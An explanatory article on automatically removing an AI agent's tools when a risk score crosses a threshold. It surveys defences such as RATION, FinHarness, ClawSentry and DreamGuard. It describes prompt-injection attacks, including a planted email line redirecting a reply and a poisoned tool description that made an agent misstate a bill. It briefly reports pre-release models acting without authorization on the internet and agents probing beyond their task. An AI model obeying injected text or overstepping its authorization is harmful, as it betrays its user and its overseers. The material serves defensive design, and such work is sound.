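# Removing a tool from an AI agent when a risk threshold is crossed

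## How an agent uses tools, and what removing one means

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with ordinary software. The model proposes an action, such as opening a file or sending a message. The software carries it out and returns the result to the model, which proposes the next action. The functions the model can request are its tools. Because every action passes through the software before it has any effect, the software can remove a tool in the middle of a task. It can do so automatically once a risk score reaches a set threshold. The risk score is a running estimate of how dangerous it is to let the agent continue with its current tools.

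The example throughout is an invented office assistant that works for one employee and has six tools. `search_mail` finds messages, `read_mail` opens one, and `read_file` opens a document in the company's file store. `create_draft` saves an unsent message, `send_email` sends one, and `share_file` gives another person access to a document. The employee asks the assistant to find a supplier's latest message and reply with the delivery date from the project plan.

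### One turn of the loop

A turn begins when the application, the program a developer has built around the model, sends the model the user's words and a tool list. The list gives each tool's name, its description and a schema that defines its arguments. OpenAI explains in its guide to function calling that its service inserts these definitions into the system message, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. The model therefore receives each tool as text. It responds with prose or with a tool call, a structured request that names one tool and fills in its arguments. For the supplier task, the first call would probably be `search_mail` with the supplier's name.

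At this point nothing has happened in the mailbox. The call goes to the executor, the part of the application that matches the name to a function and runs it. The sample executor in OpenAI's guide is only a few lines long, with one branch for `get_weather`, one for `send_email` and an error for any other name. The application then sends the function's output and the conversation so far back to the model, and the loop repeats until the model stops calling tools. The application normally sends the tool list again with each request, so it can send a shorter list at step five than at step four.

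Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own." A model that writes "I have emailed the supplier" has sent no email unless an executor ran `send_email`. A model whose prompt forbids sending can still propose to send, and then only the executor can stop the email. For this reason, Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, say that "the model is never the control" in guidance covered by Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*.

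Anthropic, rather than the developer, executes a few tools, such as web search, on its own servers, and the work is usually complete before the application receives any record of the model's call. The developer can leave such a tool out of the request but usually cannot intervene between the model's call and its execution. Convenience libraries pose a milder version of the same problem. Anthropic's *Tool runner (SDK)* describes a component that runs tools as soon as the model calls them, and directs developers who want human approval or conditional execution to write the loop themselves.

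### The permitted set and four ways to restrict it

The permitted set, A(t), is the set of tools that the agent may use at step *t*. For the office assistant, A(0) contains all six tools. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, use a very similar set, called the visible set, from which the agent picks one tool at each step. They make the important assumption that the software serving the model treats the visible set as the complete set of callable tools. If a developer deletes `send_email` from the tool list but leaves its branch in the executor, a model that produces the name anyway will still send the message, so `send_email` is still in A(t).

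People use "blocking a tool" for at least four different measures, and these do different things to A(t).

| Measure | What happens to the permitted set | What the assistant can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed allow-list | A(t) = A(0) at every step | Use every tool on the original list, whatever it has since read |
| Refusing one call | A(t+1) = A(t) | Call the same tool again, perhaps with other arguments |
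| Removing a tool for the rest of the session | A(s) = A(t) without `send_email`, for every later step s | Search, read, draft and share |
| Stopping the agent | The loop ends, so there is no later set | Nothing, until someone restarts it |

A fixed allow-list is the simplest of these, and it can work well. In *AgentDojo*, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested a version in which the model chose the tools it would need before it saw any outside data. With this filter, simulated attacks succeeded in 7.5% of cases. Many of the user tasks required only reading, while the attacker needed to write or send something. The filter fails when the tools can't be planned in advance. It also fails when the tools needed for the task are enough to carry out the attack, as they were in 17% of the test cases. The supplier task has this second problem. It ends with a reply, so `send_email` has to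 be on the list from the start and is available when the assistant opens a message from outside the company.

Refusing a single call makes sense when the problem is in that call's arguments, such as a wrong recipient. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification of a standard for connecting models to tools, recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call. The agent still has the tool after a denial, so the next call needs a new judgment, and an attacker whose text is still in the conversation can try again.

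Removing the tool for the rest of the session ends those attempts, but it also blocks the legitimate reply. If the worry is that the project plan will leave the company, removing `send_email` achieves little while `share_file` remains, so it makes sense to remove the whole action class, here every tool that sends data outside. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, a server's tool list may change over time and may depend on the caller's authorization, but it must not vary by connection or as a side effect of other requests. A mail server that follows this rule therefore cannot drop `send_email` for one session based on what that session has read. Either the application has to remove the tool, or someone has to change the agent's credentials.

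Stopping the agent is the least selective measure. The guidance that Help Net Security describes includes circuit breakers that suspend an agent when it violates a threshold, without waiting for a human to confirm. It lists disabling tool access separately, as one of four layers of containment that should act together once something has gone wrong. An assistant that loses only its two outward tools can still find the delivery date and leave a draft for the employee to send.

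### Why `send_email` and `share_file` are different

The first three tools only read. `create_draft` changes something, but the draft sits in the employee's own mailbox, where she can correct or delete it. A sent message is in somebody else's mailbox. The employee can withdraw access to a shared document, but someone may already have read or copied it. Sending a message and sharing a document are external actions, meaning that their effects reach people or systems outside the agent's own workspace.

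Iyer and Babu sort tools similarly. Read-only tools are low risk, tools that make reversible changes to the user's own data are medium, and tools whose actions are irreversible, visible to outsiders or transfer value are high. They rate `create_draft` as medium and both `send_email` and `share_file` as high. The boundaries are not obvious, and their two annotators disagreed on some labels, such as whether `create_draft` was low or medium. Iyer and Babu settled these disagreements by taking the higher label.

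The reading tools still carry risk. `read_mail` brings strangers' text into the conversation, and `read_file` brings in the company's secrets. Neither tool sends anything out, but both change what a later `send_email` could do.

### How a safe tool becomes an unsafe one

Prompt injection is the most studied way for risk to rise during a task. An attacker hides instructions in content that the agent will read, to make it act against its user. Suppose the supplier's message contains a line telling the assistant to forward the project plan to another address. The assistant may treat that line as a command because, as Debenedetti and colleagues explain, language models operate on text and lack a formal way to distinguish instructions from data. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) adds that injection threatens more than content integrity once the model holds credentials or can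 act, because the same text can then lead it to disclose data or change a system without authorization.

A model can misuse a tool by mistake, without any attacker. The assistant may confuse two contacts with the same first name, or take a date from an old version of the plan. Iyer and Babu list a hallucinated plan and a single mis-step alongside injection as things that can trigger a dangerous tool merely because it is available. Such errors can compound, because a wrong guess at step two is still in the conversation at step six, where it looks like an established fact.

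Overreach is action beyond what the user authorized that results from neither an outsider's instruction nor a slip of this kind. For example, the assistant might share the whole project folder so that the supplier can look up the date directly. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* cites an Anthropic incident report on a more serious case, in which pre-release models took unauthorized actions on the live internet during evaluations. The evaluators had deliberately run those models without cyber safeguards, in environments that had internet access, sometimes by design and sometimes through misconfiguration. The case shows that overreach happens, but it doesn't show how often an ordinary office assistant would do it.

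The code of `send_email` stays the same throughout, but the risk of using it changes. At step zero the conversation holds only the employee's request, so a stray message could leak little else. After `read_file` it could leak the supplier's prices. After `read_mail` somebody outside the company may be influencing where the message goes. Rittenhouse and Johnson, in guidance covered by Help Net Security, advise against combining access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally in one agent. The office assistant has all three from its first request. Removing its tools for communicating externally partway through is a weaker safeguard than keeping the capabilities separate from the start, because the assistant keeps all three until the session has used the first two. A fixed risk label per tool cannot account for what the session has already done,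 and Iyer and Babu concede that their tiers miss risk that depends on the sequence of actions.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The classic statement of the principle of least privilege in computer security comes from *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), in which Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This was meant to limit the damage from accidents and errors as well as malice. According to *Security Design Principles* (2012), the paper expanded a 1974 article in which Saltzer had listed five design principles from his work on Multics, an early multi-user system. How the principle applies to an agent depends on what counts as "the job". If it is the whole supplier task, the assistant needs `send_email` throughout, but if it is the present step, the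 assistant needs the tool only at the end, and holding it while reading outside mail is excess privilege. Taking a tool back fits the definition of "revoke" in Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary, which is to take away previously authorized access.

A confused deputy is a program that has legitimate authority and unknowingly misuses it on someone else's behalf. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, took the idea from an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write files in its home directory so that it could record usage statistics. The company kept its billing file in the same directory. A user who had learned the billing file's name told the compiler to write debugging output to that file, and the compiler overwrote the bills. Hardy's explanation was that the compiler "serves two masters" and could not express which one's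 authority it was using for a given write. He did not blame the code that wrote the output, which had been correct until the company gave the compiler its extra permission. His remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that both names an object and authorizes its use. The compiler would then write debugging output only with a token from the person who asked for it.

Iyer and Babu call language model agents confused deputies "by construction". The office assistant fits this description because it sends mail with the employee's authority and takes in text from anyone who writes to her. Once `send_email` is removed, neither the employee nor the people who write to her can get the assistant to send a message, so there is no need to determine whose wish a given call expresses.

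A related measure hides a high-risk tool from the agent until a trusted step, such as confirming the recipient, has authorized it. In tests on simulated tasks with planted instructions, a scripted agent that obeyed every injection it could carry out made the attacker's call every time when it could see all the tools, and never when the gating was on. Seven commercial and open models made the attacker's call in 25% of trials under a filter that ignored risk, and in none under the gated version. The zero rate follows almost directly from the set-up, because an agent cannot call a tool that the software will not run. The protection failed, as predicted, when injected text could forge the authorization. The method also does not prevent bad arguments to a tool that the agent is authorized to use.

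### How researchers measure attacks and their cost

An agent security benchmark is a set of simulated workplaces with tools, tasks and planted attacks. AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024, is one of the most widely used. It simulates an office workspace, a Slack team, a travel agency and a bank. It has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and 27 injection tasks, which are attackers' goals such as sending a security code to an outside address. Pairing every user task with every injection task in the same environment gives 629 security cases. In each run, the benchmark plants the attacker's text in data that a tool will return, then runs the agent. Fixed code checks the result, largely by comparing the simulated environment before and after. The designers avoided using a language model as judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

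Two measures from this benchmark recur in research on restricting tools. The attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the attacker's goal is met. Utility under attack is the share in which the agent solves the user's task correctly and without adversarial side effects. If the assistant answers the supplier but also leaks the plan, the run counts toward the attack success rate and not toward utility under attack. A third measure, benign utility, is the share of user tasks that the agent solves when nobody is attacking.

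A low attack success rate means little without the utility figures, because an agent with no tools would also have a rate of zero. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports a less extreme loss of utility. Without any defence, DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a recent model, resisted AgentDojo's standard attack in more than 90% of cases. Adding a filter called PIGuard lowered the attack success rate to 0.0%, but benign utility fell from 89.5% to 54.4%, which would be a bad trade for most office uses.

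The attack figure also depends on what researchers count as a successful attack. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) found the same term used for several outcomes, including selecting a malicious tool, disclosing information and changing an outside system. The difference matters for tool removal because an attack can reach one of these outcomes and not another. If the assistant proposes a malicious `send_email` call and the executor rejects it, the attack counts as a success in a study that measures tool selections but as a failure in one that measures delivered messages.

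Results on one benchmark are also a poor guide to results on another. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested a defence that had a 1.9% attack success rate on AgentDojo and found a rate more than four times as high on its own, less predictable tasks. *AgentDrift* (2026) cites work in which a simple sanitizer brought attack success to zero on four public benchmarks, and whose authors took this as a sign that the benchmarks were too easy. *The Same Zero* (2026) points out that identical rates can rest on different guarantees. A zero that reflects how a model happened to behave in one context may not hold on another benchmark, whereas a zero that comes from an executor with no way to send the message does not depend on the model's behaviour.

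## Measuring risk and setting the threshold

Software that removes a tool automatically needs something to measure while the agent works and a limit to compare it with. Researchers have based measurements on single tool calls, totals, rates and predictions, and some simple events can trigger a removal without a score. The limit is harder to justify. Most published systems set it by hand or by counting false alarms, and neither method accounts for the consequences of a wrong decision.

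### Risk-based access control before agents

Most organisations control access by identity. Under discretionary access control, the owner of a file decides who may open it. Under role-based access control, permissions come with a job, so every accountant can open the ledger. Neither method tracks the total risk a user has already taken on.

In 2004 JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US government, proposed an alternative. JASON examined the limits of the traditional models and argued that access decisions should explicitly include how much risk is acceptable, according to *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026). In 2007 Cheng and colleagues presented fuzzy multi-level security as an experiment in access control that adapts to quantified risk. *RATION* groups it with later work that concentrated on estimating the risk of individual accesses, including a 2008 proposal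 to trade risk in markets and a 2011 study of patient privacy.

Few organisations adopted the idea, and most of the research went no further than concepts and designs. Du and colleagues suggest that the older methods were good enough for people. Most employees act in good faith, audits and punishment deter many of the rest, and a person can do only limited damage in an hour. An agent works at machine speed, punishment does not deter it, and it may do things that its permissions allow but an employee would rarely do. This explanation is plausible, but Du and colleagues want to revive the idea, and they offer the explanation only as a possibility.

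Their version for agents has four steps: estimate the risk of each access, add up the risk over time, set a threshold for the task, and compare the total with the threshold before allowing the next access. Adding up the risk matters because a series of permitted actions can do harm that no single one would. In their example, an injected log entry leads an agent to restart a service repeatedly. The agent has permission for each restart, but together the restarts keep the service from coming back up.

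### A score for each call

The simplest measurement looks at one proposed call at a time. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FINHARNESS*, score calls this way for agents that do financial work, such as approving loans. FinHarness computes a query score from the user's words and a tool score from the proposed call, and takes the higher of the two:

s(t) = max(query score, tool score)

Fixed rules compute both scores without a language model. The kind of action requested, a large amount of money and a risky product each add to the query score, while pressure on the agent or a known injection phrase sets it to 0.85 immediately. Other rules compare the message with earlier ones. The query score normally carries over to the next turn at 70% of its value, so a weak warning sign soon fades. The score stops fading once the user has invoked a fake test mode, a nonexistent approval code, or a person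 or account that nothing in the record supports. The tool score is the highest of five ratings, which cover the tool's permission level, dangerous parameters, odd arguments, warning signs in the data so far, and a suspicious order of calls, such as a critical change with no check before it.

Taking the maximum means one high score is enough to cross the threshold. If an ordinary-sounding request scored 0.1 and the resulting `share_file` call scored 0.8, the maximum would be 0.8, whereas the average would be 0.45 and might stay below the threshold.

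FinHarness also adds up the last five scores. In one example from Jia and colleagues, an attacker with a fake invoice keeps each step's score at 0.22. The sum is 0.88 after four steps and 1.10 after five, above the limit of 1.0. Crossing the limit only sends the call to a stronger language model for review, GPT-4o instead of GPT-4o-mini. If the reviewing model labels the call unsafe, FinHarness refuses it. If the label is "uncertain", the agent receives the evidence and may continue. The agent keeps the tool in either case.

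The five-step sum would also make a poor trigger for removing a tool. It sent 20.3% of the steps in legitimate cases and 19.8% of the steps in attacks to the stronger model, so these figures give no evidence that it can distinguish the two. Comparing whole sessions might give a different result, because the figures count steps and FinHarness stopped some attacks early.

The system as a whole did better, reducing attack success from 38.3% to 15.0% on FinVault, a benchmark with 107 attacks and 107 legitimate cases. Approval of legitimate cases fell from 41.1% to 39.3%. When GPT-4o reviewed every step without any of the scoring, attack success was 17.8% and approval of legitimate cases was 36.4%, which is not significantly different. The scoring mattered more when GPT-4o also reviewed every step. Attack success then fell to 8.4%, but this required 646 calls to the stronger model instead of 138.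 Jia and colleagues ran each case once and did not test attackers who knew the rules.

### Totals over a whole task

RATION, the system Du and colleagues built, counts what the agent does over a whole task. Its limits come from the user's request and records of similar tasks.

Before the agent starts, a language model reads the request and the tool definitions and lists any limits the user stated. A limit can restrict an argument to certain values ("send only to Alice"), cap a single action ("at most $200 per transfer"), or cap a total ("at most three emails"). Ordinary code then checks every proposed call against these limits and blocks any that breaks one. Text in a supplier's message cannot change the limits, because RATION fixes them before the agent reads any messages.

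The model has instructions not to invent limits for details that the agent will only discover later. The employee asks the office assistant to reply to a supplier but gives no address, so the assistant has to find it in her mailbox. RATION would then probably have no limit on the recipient, so an injected line could redirect the reply without breaking a recipient limit.

The other kind of limit comes from past runs. A language model sorts old requests into categories, such as correspondence or scheduling. For each category, RATION lists the tools that the agent used in normal runs and permits only those. It also records three totals per run: all tool calls, calls that change data or contact a third party, and tokens, the units of text that the model processes. The limit for each total is the 95th percentile of past runs. For example, with 100 past correspondence tasks, RATION would sort them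 from fewest to most calls that change data or contact a third party, and use the 95th value, say 3, as the limit. With fewer than 20 past runs, the limit is the highest value on record.

RATION tracks the three totals separately. If new tasks resemble old ones, up to 5% of sound runs will exceed each limit, so up to 15% could exceed at least one of the three.

When a call would take a total past its limit, RATION holds the call and prompts the agent to reread the user's request and consider whether the call is necessary. If the agent proposes the call again, RATION checks it against a limit 1.5 times as high. A limit of 3 rises to 4.5, so the fourth call goes through on the second attempt. RATION holds the fifth call and raises the limit to 6.75, and so on.

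Crossing one of these behavioural thresholds therefore prompts the agent to reconsider but never removes a tool, so `send_email` stays in the permitted set A(t) however many times the agent crosses the limit. The category's tool list does withhold tools, but RATION sets it before the task and doesn't change it afterwards, so it is a fixed allow-list. Du and colleagues chose prompting because their benchmarks have no human present. In ordinary use, they would expect the software to ask the user. A developer could make the same thresholds remove `send_email` and `share_file` instead, but the results below would provide little evidence of how well that works.

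### What RATION achieved

Du and colleagues tested RATION on four benchmarks. DTap is recent and covers 14 fields of work, and an automated attacker wrote its attacks. AgentDyn has open-ended tasks. AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench are older. Each cell gives the percentage without any defence, then with RATION.

| Benchmark | Attack success rate | Utility under attack | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
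| DTap | 38.7 → 16.5 | 65.7 → 69.1 | 80.7 → 80.4 |
| AgentDyn | 53.7 → 1.4 | 55.1 → 57.3 | 68.3 → 63.3 |
| AgentDojo | 62.5 → 0.0 | 58.2 → 76.9 | 86.0 → 83.6 |
| Agent Security Bench | 46.8 → 0.0 | 47.5 → 59.0 | 77.8 → 80.0 |

These results are strong because several of the competing defences lowered attack success by making the agent much less useful, most obviously a filter that withholds tools before the task begins. But the three near-zero figures come from GPT-4.1, an older model that Du and colleagues chose partly because attacks on it still succeeded often enough to measure. They used GPT-5.4 on DTap, where results differed widely from the average in some domains. Attack success fell from 40.6% to 4.0% in customer service but only from 48.5% to 39.4% in medical work.

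To see which parts of RATION mattered, they switched the controls on one at a time. These are the percentages on AgentDyn:

| Controls switched on | Attack success rate | Utility under attack | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7 | 55.1 | 68.3 |
| Limits on single calls, from the request | 22.4 | 59.4 | 65.0 |
| Also limits on totals, from the request | 9.1 | 63.0 | 65.0 |
| Also the list of permitted tools | 5.9 | 63.6 | 70.0 |
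| Also the behavioural thresholds | 1.4 | 57.3 | 63.3 |

On AgentDyn, attack success fell by 52.3 points, of which the user's own stated limits account for 44.6. The behavioural thresholds, the part closest to a running risk score, account for another 4.5. They also lowered utility under attack by 6.3 points and benign utility by 6.7 points, although AgentDyn has so few tasks that the margin of error on benign utility is about 12 points either way. On DTap's telecom tasks, the same thresholds left attack success unchanged at 6.4%, while utility under attack rose slightly, from 77.0% to 79.2%.

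A warning can evidently work, but a developer could not rely on it. On AgentDyn, a request to reconsider apparently stopped most of the attacks that had got past the other controls, but on the telecom tasks it stopped none. The guidance that Help Net Security covers goes further, justifying its automatic circuit breakers on the grounds that an agent shown a warning will not stop and reconsider as a person would.

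The choice of percentile made little difference. With the limit at the 80th percentile, the 95th percentile and the maximum, attack success on AgentDyn was 1.1%, 1.4% and 1.0%, and utility under attack was 59.3%, 57.3% and 59.1%, respectively. Du and colleagues interpret this as robustness. It could also mean that the comparison was weak, because the 95th percentile and the maximum are the same number in any category with fewer than 20 past runs. Some of the variation may therefore be chance.

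The choice of past runs mattered more. RATION normally learned its limits from other tasks in the same benchmark, a history about as representative as possible. When Du and colleagues trained it on requests invented by a language model instead, attack success barely changed on any benchmark, but benign utility on Agent Security Bench fell from 80.0% to 48.3%. A company with a new agent and no logs would be closer to the second case.

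RATION was also tested against attackers who knew how it worked and could try up to 200 times per task. On the telecom tasks, the attack success rate rose from 6.4% to 12.0% with one automated method and 15.7% with another. All of these successes relied on altering tool descriptions, which RATION treats as trustworthy. In one case, the attacker added a false billing rule to the description of the `query_bill` tool. The agent looked up the right bill, which was for $75.89, but told the user that she owed $80.00. Restoring the original descriptions before each run reduced the success rate of both methods to 1.2%, even after the attackers had optimised again. But removing every outward tool would not have stopped the billing attack, because the harm was in what the agent told its own user.

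Totals can also catch an agent that goes beyond its task when there is no attacker. In 12 tasks where a requested web page was missing, an undefended agent behaved unsafely in 83.3% of runs, mostly by probing parts of the site it hadn't been asked to visit. With RATION, it behaved unsafely in none. Each extra attempt to find the page looks reasonable on its own, but a run with a dozen of them looks unlike any normal run.

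### Rates in a time window

A total never falls, so a long, harmless session will eventually reach any fixed limit. A rate avoids this by counting only recent activity. *ClawSentry* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses rates in a program that sits between coding agents, such as Codex and Claude Code, and their tools. Ten calls to one tool within five seconds set a session score of 2. Twenty calls to one tool within a minute, or 60 across all tools, set it to at least 1. Recent high-risk events can also raise the score, and in the benchmark runs they expired after 300 seconds.

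The session score, D4, is one of six inputs to an overall score. D1 to D3 rate the danger of the tool, its target and the command. D5 rises when there is little reason to trust the agent or its workspace, and D6 when there are signs of injection. With the weights for the high-security setting, the formula is:

B = 0.40 × max(D1, D2, D3) + 0.25 × D4 + 0.15 × D5

S = B × (1 + 0.70 × D6/3)

Risk is medium from a score of 0.50, high from 1.20 and critical from 1.80. A burst of ten calls adds 0.25 × 2 = 0.50, so it can take a session to medium by itself. Adding an injection signal of 3 would raise the score only to 0.85. With these weights, speed alone cannot make a session high-risk.

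This seems sensible for the office assistant. If the employee asks for a summary of the month's mail, the assistant might well call `read_mail` 20 times in a minute, but leaking the project plan takes only one email. Rates are useful against floods, such as when an agent starts writing to every contact in the address book, but they miss an attacker who needs only one action or is willing to wait.

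In ClawSentry, fixed rules can settle a case regardless of the score, and unclear cases go to a language model. ClawSentry also keeps a record of what it has refused during a session, including the capability and the target as well as the wording of the call. If it had refused to email the project plan to an outside address, it could detect an attempt to share the plan with the same address through `share_file`. This is closer to withdrawing an action class than anything in FinHarness or RATION, but it is narrower than removing a tool because the agent can still use `send_email` for everything else.

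Wang and colleagues tested it against malicious skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent can install. Across five combinations of agent and model, attacks succeeded 9.1% to 15.0% of the time, compared with 33.5% to 49.7% in the benchmark's published results for the same combinations without protection. On clean tasks with clean skills, the protected agents succeeded 98.7% of the time. The figures cover the whole system, including a review of each package before its first use, so they do not show how much the rate rules contributed.

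### Predictions from the whole history

Scores, totals and rates describe what has already happened or what the agent is proposing now. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tries to predict where a session is heading. In its motivating example, an agent finds an internal file, moves it to a shared workspace and later creates a public link, a sequence that is dangerous even though each step looks routine.

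DreamGuard uses a small neural network that keeps a summary of the session and updates it after every step. Given a proposed action, the network predicts how the summary will change and produces two scores. The hazard score *h* estimates whether this action would cause harm immediately. The second score, *r*, estimates whether the session so far is leading towards harm. Since *r* is noisy, DreamGuard smooths it in two ways. One is a running average *e*, which gives older values less and less weight:

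e(t) = β × e(t−1) + (1 − β) × r(t)

The other is *m*, a plain average over the most recent steps. A "noisy-or" rule then combines the evidence. Leaving out the weights that DreamGuard applies to each term, the rule is:

S = 1 − (1 − h)(1 − e)(1 − m)

If all three are 0.3, S is 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66, so several weak signs can add up to a strong one. DreamGuard blocks an action when *h* alone passes one threshold and holds it when S passes another. The published procedure ends at the first hold or block, so it does not cover which tools the agent should keep afterwards.

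Lin and colleagues set these thresholds with more care than the other groups. They ran DreamGuard on sessions known to be safe and recorded the highest score in each. With 99 such sessions, they would sort these scores from lowest to highest and use the 95th as the threshold to allow false alarms in about 5% of safe sessions. Because each session contributes one score, a long session with many chances to raise an alarm still counts only once.

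On SafetyDrift, the benchmark that supplied the training data, DreamGuard caught 96.3% of unsafe sessions in the held-out test and raised false alarms in 3.7% of safe ones. It usually acted several steps before the harmful action. The 3.7% is probably one false alarm in 27 safe sessions, because the reported false-alarm rates for this benchmark are all multiples of 1/27. With the same thresholds on AgentDojo, DreamGuard caught 76.9% of unsafe sessions and raised false alarms in 29.4% of safe ones. A threshold that works for one kind of task may therefore be far too strict for another. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds on average, so speed isn't an obstacle.

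### Events that need no score

Some events are informative enough to act on directly. The best known is the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally, which guidance covered by Help Net Security advises against. Software can watch for this combination while the agent works by keeping just two yes-or-no records of whether the session has read anything private and whether it has read anything from outside. Once both are true, the software removes every tool that sends data out.

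Once the office assistant has called both `read_mail` and `read_file`, in either order, it can call only `search_mail`, `read_mail`, `read_file` and `create_draft`. This rule doesn't depend on a risk score that an attacker could persuade the system to lower. It also works from the first day. The same guidance recommends collecting at least 30 days of data before tuning detection rules for an agent, and the agent will be running during that time.

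However, the rule fires every time the assistant does the supplier task legitimately, just before it needs `send_email`. It treats every outside message as hostile and every internal file as secret, even though the reply contains only a delivery date that the supplier is supposed to have.

Narrower events cause fewer false alarms. For example, ClawSentry rates a call as critical without computing a score when a dangerous tool is about to act on stored credentials. An office assistant's work rarely requires that, so the rule would seldom interrupt legitimate work, but it would also miss the leaked project plan.

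### A threshold based on costs

Whether an event trigger is too strict depends on how much harm false alarms and missed attacks do. Let *p* be the chance that the session has gone wrong, through an attack or a mistake. Let *H* be the expected harm of leaving the tool in place if the session has gone wrong, and *L* the loss from removing the tool if the session is sound.

Leaving the tool in place has an expected cost of p × H. Removing it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × L. Removal is the better choice when

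p × H > (1 − p) × L

which rearranges to

p > L / (L + H)

Suppose that removing `send_email` needlessly does 2 units of harm in lost time, and that leaving it in a compromised session does 198 units of harm on average. The lost time is what the employee spends finding the supplier's message, looking up the date and writing the reply herself. The threshold is then 2/(2 + 198), or 0.01, so the software should remove the tool once the chance that the session is compromised exceeds 1%.

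Suppose the assistant keeps `create_draft`, so the employee only has to check the draft and press send. If this reduces L to 0.2, the threshold falls to 0.2/198.2, or about 0.001, which means it makes sense to remove the tool at a one-in-a-thousand chance of trouble. The threshold therefore depends heavily on what the agent can still do afterwards, and providing a good fallback may be easier than building a better detector.

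This also gives a way to judge the event trigger. For a session that has read both outside mail and internal files, *p* is the share of such sessions that go wrong. If that share is one in 500, removing the outward tools every time would be wasteful at L = 2. At L = 0.2 it would be worthwhile, even though nearly every removal would stop a legitimate action (a false block).

H should include only the harm that the removal prevents. If the software removes `send_email` but leaves `share_file`, an attacker may still get the plan out through `share_file`. If that halves the harm prevented, to 99, the threshold roughly doubles to 0.02. Refusing a single call needs a separate calculation, since it is usually less disruptive than removing the tool and prevents only the harm from that call.

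Removing a tool causes some losses whether or not the session was sound, such as the reviewer's time. If that loss is *c*, the threshold becomes (L + c)/(L + H). With L = 2, H = 198 and c = 1, it is 0.015. *NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) includes a loss of this kind in a system that checks an agent's plan before any of it runs. It assigns a loss of 1 to blocking a plan, 0.3 to asking the user to confirm it, 0.1 to asking the agent to revise it and 0 to letting it through. It adds separate penalties for allowing unsafe plans and for obstructing safe ones.

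In practice, Hossain and colleagues did not use these penalties to set their thresholds. They kept the thresholds at 0.75 and 0.70 for all 25 combinations of penalties they tried, because changing them made no difference to how many unsafe plans the system caught. Fixed rules did most of the detection. The 0.75 threshold mainly determines whether a plan that has broken one critical rule is blocked outright or sent to the user for confirmation. It can be much higher than 0.01 because, in either case, the plan does not run without someone's approval.

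### Why a raw score cannot stand in for *p*

The cost formula works only if *p* is a calibrated probability, meaning that it matches how often things go wrong. For example, about 20 of every 100 sessions with a score of 0.2 should turn out to be bad. Most of the scores above are not presented as calibrated. Jia and colleagues describe the numbers in FinHarness as severity ratings that they set by hand, so 0.85 for a known injection phrase means "very serious", not "85% likely". ClawSentry's score can go above 1, so it isn't a probability. In DreamGuard, the training target for *r* shrinks by a fixed formula the further a step is from the harmful action, so even a perfectly trained *r* would not be the probability of harm.

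Putting such a score into the formula would make the office assistant lose `send_email` almost immediately in every session, because nearly every call in FinHarness that does anything has a score above 0.01.

The formula can't use false-alarm rates either. RATION's 95th percentile and DreamGuard's 5% allowance both describe how often a sound session sets off the alarm. The formula needs the share of sessions setting off the alarm that have gone wrong, which depends on how common bad sessions are.

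FinHarness provides real numbers to illustrate this. Before the agent had used any tool, its query rules flagged 53 of 107 attacks and 3 of 107 legitimate cases. So 53 of the 56 flagged cases, or 94.6%, were attacks. But half of the benchmark consists of attacks. If the rules flagged the same proportions in an office where attacks are rarer, the picture would change:

| Share of sessions under attack | Chance that a flagged session is under attack | Remove at L = 2? | Remove at L = 0.2? |
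|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 94.6% | Yes | Yes |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | Yes | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.7% | Yes | Yes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.18% | No | Yes |

The flag is the same in every row, but what it implies about the session varies by a factor of about 500. Three false alarms are also little data for any of these estimates, and one more would noticeably lower the last three percentages.

A developer with labelled examples can convert a raw score into a probability. Hossain and colleagues used Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from scores to observed outcomes:

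p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × score + b))

The method chooses *a* and *b* so that the results match the examples as closely as possible. It reduced the average gap between predicted and actual rates by a factor of about 6.5, to 0.013. That average error of 1.3 percentage points is larger than both thresholds in the office example (1% and 0.1%), though it would be excellent for many purposes. The calibration set contained only 60 examples, which is far too few to tell a one-in-a-thousand risk from a one-in-a-hundred risk. The examples were also synthetic, and the designers chose the mix of safe and unsafe plans, so a developer would have to correct the result for the real frequency of attacks.

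That frequency is hard to know, because successful attacks are rare and some go unnoticed. A rough estimate may still be enough. In the office example, if drafting stays available, the decision about a flagged session is the same whether one in 100 or one in 10,000 sessions is under attack, or anything in between. Without drafting, the decision changes somewhere between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000, so a better estimate would be worth getting. The estimate also needs updating when the agent's work changes. Lin and colleagues suggest recalibrating DreamGuard on data from wherever it will be used, and its jump from 3.7% to 29.4% false alarms shows how much this can matter.

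## How the permitted set shrinks and is restored

Once the score reaches the threshold, the software needs a rule for shrinking the permitted set. The rule is short, but it is harder to decide which tools to remove together and what must happen before the agent gets them back.

### The update rule

Let R(t) be the risk score at step *t*, and let F(b) be the set of tools that the software forbids in risk band *b*. After each tool result, the software does five things:

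1. It updates the score: R(t+1) = R(t) + the risk that the latest step added.
2. It finds the band *b* that contains R(t+1).
3. It subtracts that band's forbidden tools: A(t+1) = A(t) − F(b).
4. It records the reason, including the step that raised the score and the tools it removed.
5. It passes A(t+1) to the executor and builds the next tool list from it.

Suppose the developer of the office assistant sets up three bands.

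| Score | What the band forbids | Tools the assistant can keep |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | Nothing | All six |
| 0.6 to just under 0.9 | Sending data outside | `search_mail`, `read_mail`, `read_file`, `create_draft` |
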